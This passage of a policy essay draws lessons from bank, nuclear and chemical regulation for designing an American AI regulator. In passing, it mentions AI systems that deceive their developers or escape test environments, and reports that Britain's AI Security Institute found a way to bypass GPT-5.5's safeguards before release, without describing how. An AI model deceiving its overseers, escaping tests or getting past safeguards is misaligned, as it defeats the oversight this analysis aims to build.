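Although the rotating banks couldn't choose their examiner, a bank could choose its charter, the licence that establishes it and determines its supervisor. The options were a national charter under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a state charter with or without Federal Reserve membership, or a savings-bank charter under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a bureau of the Treasury. All of these charters allowed a bank to take insured deposits and make home loans.

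The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and larger firms paid more, so its income depended on attracting and keeping large firms. Washington Mutual paid between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to the Senate subcommittee that investigated the bank's collapse. Over about five years, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, but the office didn't force it to change its lending. In 2008 the FDIC wanted to give Washington Mutual a lower rating than the OTS had, but the OTS didn't agree until a week before the bank failed.

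Agarwal and colleagues cite this case as an example of inconsistent oversight by two regulators. It could also be read as a case in which the second regulator, the FDIC, had too little power. The FDIC had a strong reason to examine Washington Mutual closely because it would have to pay if the bank failed, and the losses would have emptied the deposit insurance fund had JPMorgan Chase not bought the bank. But the FDIC lacked the authority to act on what it found.

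Countrywide, then the largest U.S. mortgage lender, is the clearest case of regulator shopping. Its bank had a national charter and was supervised by the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve until March 2007, when the Office of Thrift Supervision approved its conversion to a savings bank. Executives who took part in the talks later told the Washington Post that the office had presented itself as a less antagonistic regulator. Ten months after the switch, Countrywide agreed to sell itself to Bank of America as its mortgage losses grew. Countrywide had made most of its bad loans before the switch, but the switch removed two regulators who might have forced the company to deal with them sooner.

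The insurance group AIG shows a different weakness, in which having a group supervisor on paper made a gap in oversight harder to see. AIG owned a small savings bank, and under American law that made the OTS the supervisor of the whole group, which had about a trillion dollars in assets. European rules required large financial groups to have such a supervisor, and AIG could point to the OTS. State regulators watched its insurance companies, but nobody with the right expertise watched the unit that sold credit default swaps, contracts that insured other firms against losses on mortgage securities. The government lent AIG $85 billion in September 2008, and its total commitment later reached about $182 billion. The OTS's acting director told the Senate in 2009 that the office shared responsibility. The case helped persuade Congress to create the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Congress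 also abolished the OTS, which closed in 2011.

These failures are a poor sample because they are famous. Studies of ordinary charter changes have more mixed results. The economist Richard Rosen examined switches in the 1980s and 1990s and found the evidence more consistent with useful competition than with a race to the bottom. Banks that switched tended to earn better returns afterwards, perhaps because they had found a regulator who understood their business. Marcelo Rezende of the Federal Reserve used confidential ratings and found that banks received more favourable ratings after switching, which suggests that supervisors competed for them by being lenient. The Washington Post counted at least 30 banks that had avoided federal enforcement action since 2000 by moving to state supervision.

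The two economists' results are compatible. Most banks that switch may have ordinary reasons, such as lower fees or a plan to open branches in other states, while a minority switch to escape an examiner, and that minority matters more for safety. Counting switches also understates the problem, because a supervisor who fears losing a bank may go easy on it, and then the bank has no need to leave. White's *In Defense of Regulatory Diversity* argues that the American system's variety has value despite its "maddeningly complex" structure. Lawmakers can keep much of that variety and still make escape harder, as Congress did after the crisis when it barred most banks under a formal enforcement order from changing charters.

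### Whether AI developers can shop

Parallel bodies protected banks better against a single lax regulator when all of them supervised the same bank than when the bank could choose one. This matters for AI because a developer can't swap most of the public bodies that now oversee it. A developer with customers in California, Florida and Germany is subject to the laws of all three, wherever it has its headquarters.

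| Condition for shopping | US banks before 2008 | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can change supervisor and keep its customers | Yes, by changing charter | Rarely with public bodies; yes with private verifiers, if Congress adopts them |
| The supervisor loses income when the firm leaves | Yes at the OTS and in the states | No for the AI Office or CAISI; yes for private verifiers |
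| The firm can tell who is lenient | Yes, from experience and from other banks | Only partly, since most AI supervisors are new |
| Others bear much of the loss | Yes, the deposit insurance fund and taxpayers | Yes, including people in places where the model isn't on sale |

The easiest way for an AI developer to avoid a regulator is to choose where to release. In July 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama model, one that could handle images, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation there. It objected mainly to data protection law. Such a decision takes a day, but the company loses its sales in the market it avoids, whereas a bank could change charters without losing its market. The EU's rules are therefore hard to escape for a company that wants European customers. But they give Europeans little protection against a model released only elsewhere, because someone abroad can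 still use it to attack a European hospital. If the developer publishes the model's weights, Europeans can probably download it too.

Training is slower to move. A frontier data centre takes years to build and needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so a developer won't relocate one to avoid a reporting requirement, though it might choose the site of its next one partly for the rules. Training location matters most for models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's rules largely don't cover. To oversee those models, a government needs jurisdiction over the developer's staff or computers, both of which can move.

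Where a company incorporates affects its own governance more than the safety laws it must follow. An American company can register in any state, and that state's law sets its directors' duties. In 2025, OpenAI, a Delaware company, needed the state attorney general's consent to restructure, and she attached conditions on how it oversees safety. Another developer could avoid that kind of review by registering in another state, but that wouldn't exempt it from California's safety law, SB 53.

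The choice of private verifier under the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a bank's choice of charter. A developer could change verifier without losing customers, the verifier would lose its fee, and the licence would be equally valid whoever held it. Because there are so few large developers, each would provide a larger share of a verifier's income than Washington Mutual did of the OTS's. If five firms paid equally for one verifier, each would supply 20% of its revenue. Thomas's levy on computing power would avoid this dependence, and ARI's assigned verifier would remove part of the choice. The rule for banks under enforcement orders suggests a smaller step that would fit any of these plans. A developer couldn't change verifier until it had resolved any outstanding finding against it.

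Developers can also try to influence which regulator they get before Congress has chosen one. A federal law that set a ceiling on state rules would replace several regulators with one, and companies have good reason to prefer a body they expect to be friendly. Banks had to choose among existing regulators, but AI companies can propose new ones, and OpenAI and Google have each published a design for the institution that would supervise them.

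## How a single institution fails

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would answer to an American AI regulator, and they have begun to set one up themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and model it on FINRA. Unlike the planned SAFA, however, FINRA answers to the SEC.

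The companies had first sought a framework with the government. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves.

### Capture

Capture means a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, or a political patron, instead of the public. AI companies would have unusual leverage over a lone regulator because they have most of the money, experts and evidence.

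FINRA is funded by industry, and its main protection against industry control is the narrow majority of public governors on its board. Nguyen and colleagues describe a lasting worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board loses sight of the public's priorities. FINRA's independence test checks for business ties to member firms, so it could miss a governor who hopes for a job at one. The board has 12 public and 10 industry governors, so industry would gain a majority if two public governors drifted.

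Independent experts are also scarce. Paul Christiano, whom SAFA's planners reportedly considered as a scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, though 李 notes that the planners hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. Companies could also weaken oversight through the tests, because a company that helps to write a test knows what it leaves out. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its missing test methods together with the firms it is measuring.

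Thomas answers part of this well. Each rule costs some developers more than others, so some company will usually want the body to enforce it against its rivals. But that motive disappears when a rule costs all the members about the same, and a lenient rule on a danger that mostly threatens outsiders would suit every member. Rivalry can also hurt firms outside the body. Some people in the industry fear that open-source developers will have little say in SAFA's standards, although the standards could later apply to them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …*, would accept a self-regulatory body as one part of AI oversight but warns against a system that locks in a few incumbents.

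Nguyen and colleagues want to keep industry money out of standard-setting, but they would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds common benchmarks. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. The companies would sign multiyear agreements that tie their funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw the money or the access. The weak point is funding for the standards, because the obvious source is Congress, which has given CAISI very little.

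International accounting standards were first set by an industry club that later became more independent. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts that accountants' professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. Gadinis wants a similar board for AI, with auditors who check that each developer meets the standard.

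The reform worked because the SEC had something the accountants wanted. SAFA's founders would need a similar reason to give up control, such as a government refusing to buy from developers certified by a club. Even after the reform, the accounting board's design protected it better from accounting firms than from politicians. In October 2008, under pressure from the European Commission, the board took only days to relax its rules on valuing banks' assets and skipped its usual consultation.

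### A president who can dismiss the regulator

Congress used to protect some regulators from the president by allowing him to dismiss their leaders only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the FTC, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that he had the right to do so, which ended the protection for most of these regulators.

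Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person. In his view, officials who use that power must answer to the president, and voters can hold the president responsible for them only if he can remove them. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from at-will removal. According to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*, Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the result gives the president far greater power than ever before.

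The ruling has limits. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the Court left questions about the Federal Reserve and certain specialist courts for other cases. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court sided the same day with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, because the administration had not let her argue her case. The Court also left room for an independent agency that exercises no executive power. A body that only tested models and published the results might fit that description, but one that could fine a company or stop a release almost certainly would not. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an AI regulator power and giving it independence.

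The argument for presidential control is strongest in an emergency. Stopping a model that foreign armies or criminals might exploit is partly a national security decision, and many people would rather have an elected leader make it than a little-known commissioner. Trump went further in September, posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The president also has other business with the same few companies. Early in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Defense Department use the company's Claude model for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, as Khanna (2026) recounts in *AI for the People*. When the Commerce Department forced the company to disable Fable 5 in June, the government published no findings that would show whether this dispute had played a part. A regulator whose head the president can dismiss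 would find it just as hard to show that it had judged only the model.

Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wants a new commission with power to make rules, demand reports, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. He thinks it should in principle be independent but doubts that Congress can make it so, and suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce that promise, so it would hold only while the president had something to lose by breaking it. Sunstein's preference for five members may protect the commission more, because a president would have to dismiss several people in public to take control of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a president would have to replace only one or two Commerce officials.

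### A private board and the Constitution

Thomas looks for independence outside the government. He expects any supervising agency to follow the party in power, wherever Congress puts it, but a president can't dismiss the board of a private non-profit. To keep the agency from taking over the board's work, he would let it edit rules only on subjects listed in the statute, with public comment, written reasons and court review.

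This protects the board's members better than it protects the board's rules. The supervisor has to approve every rule, so a hostile president could have the supervisor reject a strict standard for as long as he liked. He couldn't easily make the board write a lax one, although the supervisor could try to impose its own.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts that even this much independence would last. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left much of the regulation of stock exchanges to the exchanges themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve, change and replace the exchanges' rules. FINRA still does the daily work, but federal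 officials increasingly decide how it is done.

Courts have also insisted that public officials keep the final say over private regulators. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion would have put the firm out of the securities business. An AI body that refused to certify a company's main product would have a similar power.

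Together with *Slaughter*, this creates a dilemma for Thomas's plan. The more power the private board has, the more closely a government agency must supervise it, and that agency now answers to the president. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is also an awkward precedent. Congress created it in 2002 as a private corporation to inspect auditors, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down one of their protections against removal. Thomas's case should be stronger because his governors would mostly choose their own successors, whereas the SEC appointed the accounting board's members. His suggestion that Congress might name the first independent governors would weaken his case.

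Frazier would instead set up several specialised private bodies, each under an agency with expertise in its field. A cybersecurity evaluator might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biological one to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would design tests and carry out audits, and a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or stop a release. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing.

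Frazier's plan would make each private body less powerful and so easier to defend in court, but it gives up much of the purpose of a single institution. Frazier also sees a danger of forum shopping between the bodies. Loss of control is a harder problem, because no existing agency specialises in AI systems that deceive their developers or escape a test environment. CAISI would be the natural choice to handle it, but it would need powers that the plan doesn't give it.

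He also sees an advantage in private evaluation. The abstract of his longer paper, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), suggests that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government alone. Nguyen and colleagues, however, expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body that industry funds. Both could be right if allies want an evaluator independent of both the US government and the companies.

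### One supervisor's mistake

Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised nearly the whole British financial sector. It was responsible for both the soundness of firms and their treatment of customers.

According to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, Northern Rock became Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing short-term from other banks. When that lending dried up in August 2007, Northern Rock had to turn to the Bank of England, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

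About 18 months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA panel put the bank under its lightest regime and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The longer gap probably made little difference, because on the old schedule the next review would have fallen in early 2008, after the run. The bank needed a supervisor who noticed between reviews that its funding was drying up.

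The official inquiries mostly blamed the quality of supervision:

- The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2008 that the FSA had not given the bank enough resources or time, as Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock* reports.
- The FSA's internal auditors found two months later that supervisors had paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets worsened. Managers had reviewed the work poorly, key meetings had gone unrecorded and too few people had worked on the bank, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*.
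- The National Audit Office looked at the handling of the crisis. In NAO's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, it reported that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had found gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank in 2004 but had not made closing them a priority.

Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that its supervision of Northern Rock had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have saved the bank (Langton 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

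At first the FSA's board reaffirmed its approach, which was based on broad principles and placed the main responsibility on each firm's managers, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. A year later its new chairman, Adair Turner, published a review that faulted the agency's faith in markets to correct themselves. The FSA's 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland added that politicians had pressed the agency for years to regulate with a light touch.

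In April 2013 the UK government split the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in two. A new Prudential Regulation Authority at the Bank of England took over supervising the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and a Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising how firms treat customers. Supporters of the split argued that one agency couldn't give both jobs the attention they needed, and that the FSA had neglected soundness in the years before the 2008 crisis. This argument is about breadth, so it counts more against a comprehensive agency than against a minimal core.

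Evidence from other countries doesn't favour either structure. Canada had one federal supervisor for the soundness of its banks, and none of its banks failed in 2008. The United States had several, and Washington Mutual and Countrywide still got into trouble. Britain's own experience weakens the case for parallel bodies, because crisis planning was the one task that three authorities shared, and they put it off.

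A single supervisor's mistakes can go uncorrected. When the panel decided that Northern Rock was low-risk, no other body had the job of challenging that judgement. A single AI regulator could misjudge a developer in the same way, so it would need some outside check, such as the second verifier in ARI's plan or a protected channel for employees.

The risk is greatest while the institution is new. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could displace state AI laws quickly, while the test methods and assessors that the federal system depends on would take years to build. In the meantime, companies would face no working state law or federal oversight. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal body is certified as ready, preferably by someone other than the companies or the body itself.

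### Too much caution

Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, told the Bucks County Beacon that he wants a federal agency for AI like those for aviation and nuclear power, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Khanna (2026) added in September that models would need certification before release, including kill switches and human permission before an AI rewrites itself. Releasing uncertified models would carry criminal penalties.

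Critics of the Commission think it shows why this would go wrong. Josiah Neeley, an energy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, argues that its staff have every reason to prevent a meltdown and none to see plants built, and that the easiest way to prevent meltdowns is to have no new plants. A simple calculation shows how such incentives work. Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous product, D the loss from blocking a safe one, and p the probability that a given product is dangerous. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected harm, pH, is greater than the expected loss, (1 − p)D. This happens when p exceeds:

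D/(H + D)

Suppose a dangerous release does 100 times as much harm as blocking a safe model. The regulator's decisions depend on how much of each harm it bears.

| Regulator | Harm it feels (H) | Loss from blocking it feels (D) | Blocks when the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Blamed for accidents but not for delays | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Captured by industry | 10 | 1 | 9.1% |

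The balanced regulator would release models with a danger of 0.5%, which the overcautious one blocks, and block models with a danger of 5%, which the captured one releases. Trying to avoid one error can also cause the other. In the Breakthrough Institute's *We Need an NRC That Not Just Gets Out of the Way*, Jeffrey Merrifield, a former commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), complains that the agency keeps its distance from applicants partly to avoid accusations of capture.

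The history only partly supports the claim that the Commission stopped nuclear power. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only a handful in 1975, the year the Commission opened. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the oil crisis, and borrowing had become expensive. Between 2012 and 2018 the Commission licensed 14 large reactors, but utilities have finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late. Cheap natural gas had made most of the others unattractive.

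Construction costs also have several causes. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labour, accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Regulation may have had more influence than these figures show, since changing a rule during construction can also leave workers and supervisors idle. Still, even a much faster Commission would probably not have produced a boom in reactor construction. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair, called the recent interest in new reactors "mostly talk" in the Kleinman Center's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*.

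Khanna's other example, aviation, shows that approval before sale needn't stop an industry. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify every new airliner, and manufacturers keep selling them. But the agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A licensing system would hurt AI developers differently from reactor builders. Frontier developers can afford the paperwork, but a model may lose much of its commercial value during a six-month review. Meanwhile, users could turn to foreign or openly published models, some of which would be less safe than the one under review.

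Lawmakers can give a regulator reasons not to delay. Frazier proposes fixed deadlines for reviews, and temporary safeguards that might let a company release a model while it appeals. Sunstein would generally require the commission to weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules. Current reforms of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are cruder. A 2025 executive order made it review all its rules, and more than 25 rulemakings followed, according to the Innovation Reform Project (2026), which cautions that investors need policies that last long enough for plants to pay for themselves. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that other orders that year put the Commission's rulemaking under White House review, and that it must now consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits. An AI agency modelled on today's Commission would therefore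 be less independent than the comparison suggests.

### A target for spies

Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI regulator would routinely produce such information, such as which unreleased models can break into which kinds of network and how to get around each company's safeguards. According to Gadinis, Britain's AI Security Institute found a method that reliably bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model's release.

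Regulators have lost companies' secrets before. In 2016 hackers broke into the system through which listed companies file reports with the SEC, and traders used unpublished earnings results to make more than $4 million. The theft of an unreleased AI model, or of instructions for defeating its safeguards, could do much more damage.

A single institution is easier to secure, because a government can guard one building better than five. If each institution has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, one regulator with access to five developers' models would expose all five about once every fifty years. Five regulators that each had access to every model would do so almost five times as often. Five regulators that each dealt with one developer would have as many leaks as those five, but each leak would expose only one company. The safest arrangement is therefore to limit what any one body holds.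 Examiners could test models on the developer's own computers and never take a copy, although they would still have to store their findings somewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the intelligence agencies take over the protection of the regulator, it could become their subsidiary without the safeguards that normally bind those agencies. If it avoids classified work, it could miss dangerous abilities that a foreign government discovers first. They propose that a small group with security clearances pass on intelligence about threats to help improve the tests, but not write the tests. Ratings would be public, the developer would receive detailed findings in confidence, and only the specifics of dangerous abilities would be classified. They want these categories settled before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when no limits are set.

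## Whether small institutions grow

Those limits on classification are meant to prevent unplanned growth, but supporters of a minimal core are counting on it to expand later. If Congress never passes the later statutes that OpenAI's and Thomas's plans rely on, the temporary design becomes permanent. Chemicals, banking and telecoms offer decades of evidence on whether lawmakers pass such follow-up laws.

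### Four ways an institution changes

Much institutional change happens without dramatic reform. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the introduction to *Beyond Continuity*, complain that researchers tend to understate such change or treat every change as a minor adjustment. Building on their work, Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), distinguish four ways institutions change.

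| Type of change | What happens | Mahoney and Thelen's example | A case in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Lawmakers add new rules or bodies and keep the old ones | Voluntary private pensions beside Europe's public ones | Congress creates an Under Secretary beside CAISI |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world changes, so their effect shrinks | Japan's ruling party left parliamentary seats where they were as voters moved to the cities | A computing threshold stays put while smaller models become dangerous |
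| Conversion | People in charge turn the old rules to a new purpose | The YMCA moved from a religious mission to community work | In 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI and changed its priorities |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old | Markets slowly overtook state-controlled trade in China | A federal statute overrides the state AI laws |

In their account, which of these happens depends on whether opponents can block reform and how much discretion officials have in applying the rules. When opponents are weak, reformers can replace tightly written rules and reinterpret loose ones. When opponents are strong, reformers add something new beside tightly written rules, while loosely written ones tend to drift. Strong opponents can protect an old institution from repeal, but they often can't stop an addition. They also can't easily stop drift, because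 keeping an institution up to date takes a fresh effort each time.

The US Congress gives opponents many chances to block a bill, so an American AI regulator is likely to change through layering, in which new rules are added to existing ones, or drift, in which the rules stay the same while circumstances change. Supporters of a minimal core are counting on layering.

Weak institutions sometimes become strong. Congress nearly failed to create the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, and the compromise that passed made it weak more or less by design. Its staff then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges read the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, following the political scientist Robert Lieberman, describe the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The commission had allies with a steady supply of cases. A body that tests unreleased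 AI models in private would probably have fewer such allies, because outsiders would seldom know what it had found.

### A chemicals law that stood still for forty years

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA authority over industrial chemicals but exempted the roughly 62,000 already on sale from required safety testing. A company had to notify the agency before selling a new chemical, but the EPA could restrict an existing one only if it found an "unreasonable risk". *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) describes how the agency chose asbestos as its test case because it was by then widely known to cause cancer. The agency spent ten years on a rule that banned nearly all uses of asbestos in 1989.

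In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the ban down. The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would deal with the risk, but the agency had compared the ban only with doing nothing, not with milder restrictions. It had also left many of the health benefits out of its calculations, so the judges couldn't tell whether the benefits justified the cost. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the law for 25 years. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or chemical groups.

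Many officials and environmental groups blamed the asbestos ban's failure on the statute, which they said demanded an impossible weighing of costs and benefits. Rothschild disagrees. She found in the archives that the EPA had the information to justify the ban under the statute but refused to put numbers on all the harms. The agency had also lost years arguing with the White House budget office about whether asbestos was a job for the EPA or for OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. If she is right, a stronger statute alone would not have saved the ban.

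The states played a large part in getting Congress to finally amend the law in 2016. By the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on chemical harms. Manufacturers can't easily make a different product for each state, so many reformulated to meet the strictest rules. After Maine restricted bisphenol A in children's products, for example, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from everything it sold. The chemical industry then pressed Republicans for a uniform federal law. Democrats accepted wider preemption of state laws in exchange for a rule that the EPA must ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk.

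So the central regulator grew because parallel regulators had made the existing arrangement burdensome for the industry. If Congress preempts state AI laws at the start in return for a small federal office, it gives up the pressure that might later have led companies to ask for a larger one. The floor in the planned SAFE AI Act would preserve that pressure.

### What the 2016 reform has achieved

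The reform dropped the requirement to choose the least burdensome rule, gave the EPA deadlines and fees from industry, and required it to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way. The agency finished evaluating its first ten chemicals by early 2021, and in 2024 it issued final rules restricting five of them, including asbestos. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counts 38 chemicals at some stage of evaluation. American companies use about 42,000 industrial chemicals. At 20 chemicals every three and a half years, the EPA would take over 7,000 years to evaluate them all, although most would never need evaluation.

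The EPA makes rules more slowly than it completes evaluations. The law allows one year to propose a rule and two to finish it. By the middle of 2026 the agency still had to propose rules for fourteen chemicals and finalise them for three more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. An article in the National Law Review that spring reported that the agency was reconsidering four existing rules, and that a court-ordered timetable would bring many more evaluations by February 2027.

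The courts have been as hard on the new law as on the old one. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent, and the finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk. Bergeson, Engler and Schmit (2026) explain in *The East Fork Decision* that the judges held the EPA to "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most agencies face, and faulted it for disregarding information in its own files. Under ARI's plan, a court would apply a test with the same name before extending a 72-hour halt on an AI model. An AI regulator would then have three days to produce evidence good enough for a sceptical judge, and AI testing is a much younger science than toxicology.

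The asbestos ban fared better. On 19 November 2026 the same court dismissed every challenge to the 2024 version because no challenger had proved that the rule injured it. The opinion, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), does not decide whether the ban would have survived on its merits. The ban covers the remaining uses of one type of asbestos. Thirty-seven years after the first attempt at a ban, the asbestos already in older buildings is still unregulated under the act, as Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*.

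The Biden administration's procedure required the EPA to evaluate a chemical across all its uses. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has proposed letting the agency leave out particular uses, and exposures it thinks unlikely to be dangerous. This would change what an evaluation means without changing the statute's wording, which makes it a case of conversion.

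### Europe's duty to register

The European Community, like the United States, had exempted existing chemicals from the tests it required of new ones. The exemption covered about 100,000 chemicals that were on the market before September 1981. In the 1990s national authorities picked 141 of them for priority assessment, but progress was slow. In 2007 the EU abandoned that approach and adopted the REACH regulation (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), which replaced about 40 earlier laws and created the European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki.

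REACH reversed the default by requiring any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it with safety data before selling it in the EU. The requirement took effect in stages, starting with the largest volumes and the most dangerous substances in 2010 and ending with the smallest volumes in 2018. By the last deadline, about 13,600 companies had registered 21,551 substances.

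| | US law, 1976 to 2016 | US law since 2016 | REACH since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act first for an old chemical | The EPA | The EPA, to a deadline | The company |
| Chemicals with safety data or an evaluation | Tests required for fewer than 200 by 2005 | 38 at some stage of evaluation | 21,551 registered by 2018 |
| Chemicals singled out for control | Five restricted by 2005 | Five rules in 2024, one since struck down | About 250 formally named as being of very high concern, 59 of which need special permission |

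The rows measure somewhat different things. A registration is a file a company submits, while an American evaluation is a government study that can run to hundreds of pages. In 2018 German authorities found that about a third of the files they checked on high-volume chemicals fell short of the legal requirements. The EU's asbestos ban came from a 1999 directive, not from REACH.

Still, Europe now has at least some data on thousands of chemicals about which American officials have little. It collected the data through one agency that began with a simple duty covering a very wide field. Most of the American AI plans would instead give the regulator many duties over a handful of firms. Applied to AI, the European approach would require a short registration from every developer above a low threshold and close examination of only a few. This would cost the government little per company, and it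 would put small but capable developers on a list before anyone had a reason to worry about them.

### Bank regulators pile up

American banking is the standard example of layering. In 1863 Congress created national banks and the Comptroller of the Currency to supervise them. It hoped to displace the state banks, and two years later it put a 10% tax on the banknotes they issued. The number of state banks fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 300 within five years. But the surviving state banks funded themselves with deposits instead of notes. By the 1890s state banks again outnumbered national ones, and the country has had both kinds since.

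Each later addition followed a crisis. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, six years after the panic of 1907, and the FDIC in 1933, after about 9,000 banks had failed in four years. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the mortgage collapse, using consumer protection powers held by seven agencies. Six of those agencies are still open. The seventh, the Office of Thrift Supervision, closed in 2011. Its predecessor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, was also abolished, in 1989, after a wave of savings bank failures.

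Politicians have tried to remove more agencies. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed merging the federal bank supervisors into one commission. The Federal Reserve argued that it needed to examine banks to run monetary policy well, and the plan failed. Senator Christopher Dodd proposed a single bank regulator in 2009, and that failed too.

Agencies are added more often than they are removed, partly because a new agency is a visible response when the public wants action after a crisis. Closing one means a definite loss for its employees, the congressional committees that oversee it, and the banks that chose its charter and are used to its examiners, while everyone else gains only a little from a tidier system. The savings-bank supervisors were an exception because the industry that might have defended them had largely collapsed.

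Institutions change differently in countries with fewer vetoes, as Mahoney and Thelen's theory would predict. The British government, which usually controls Parliament, merged most of its financial regulators into the Financial Services Authority, then abolished that body within 16 years.

This suggests that widening one AI regulator's mandate later is easier than reducing the number of regulators. Someone who wants a single American AI regulator should therefore care a great deal about the first statute. If Congress sets up an Under Secretary of Commerce now and gives Homeland Security a kill switch after the next incident, it will probably never merge the two authorities.

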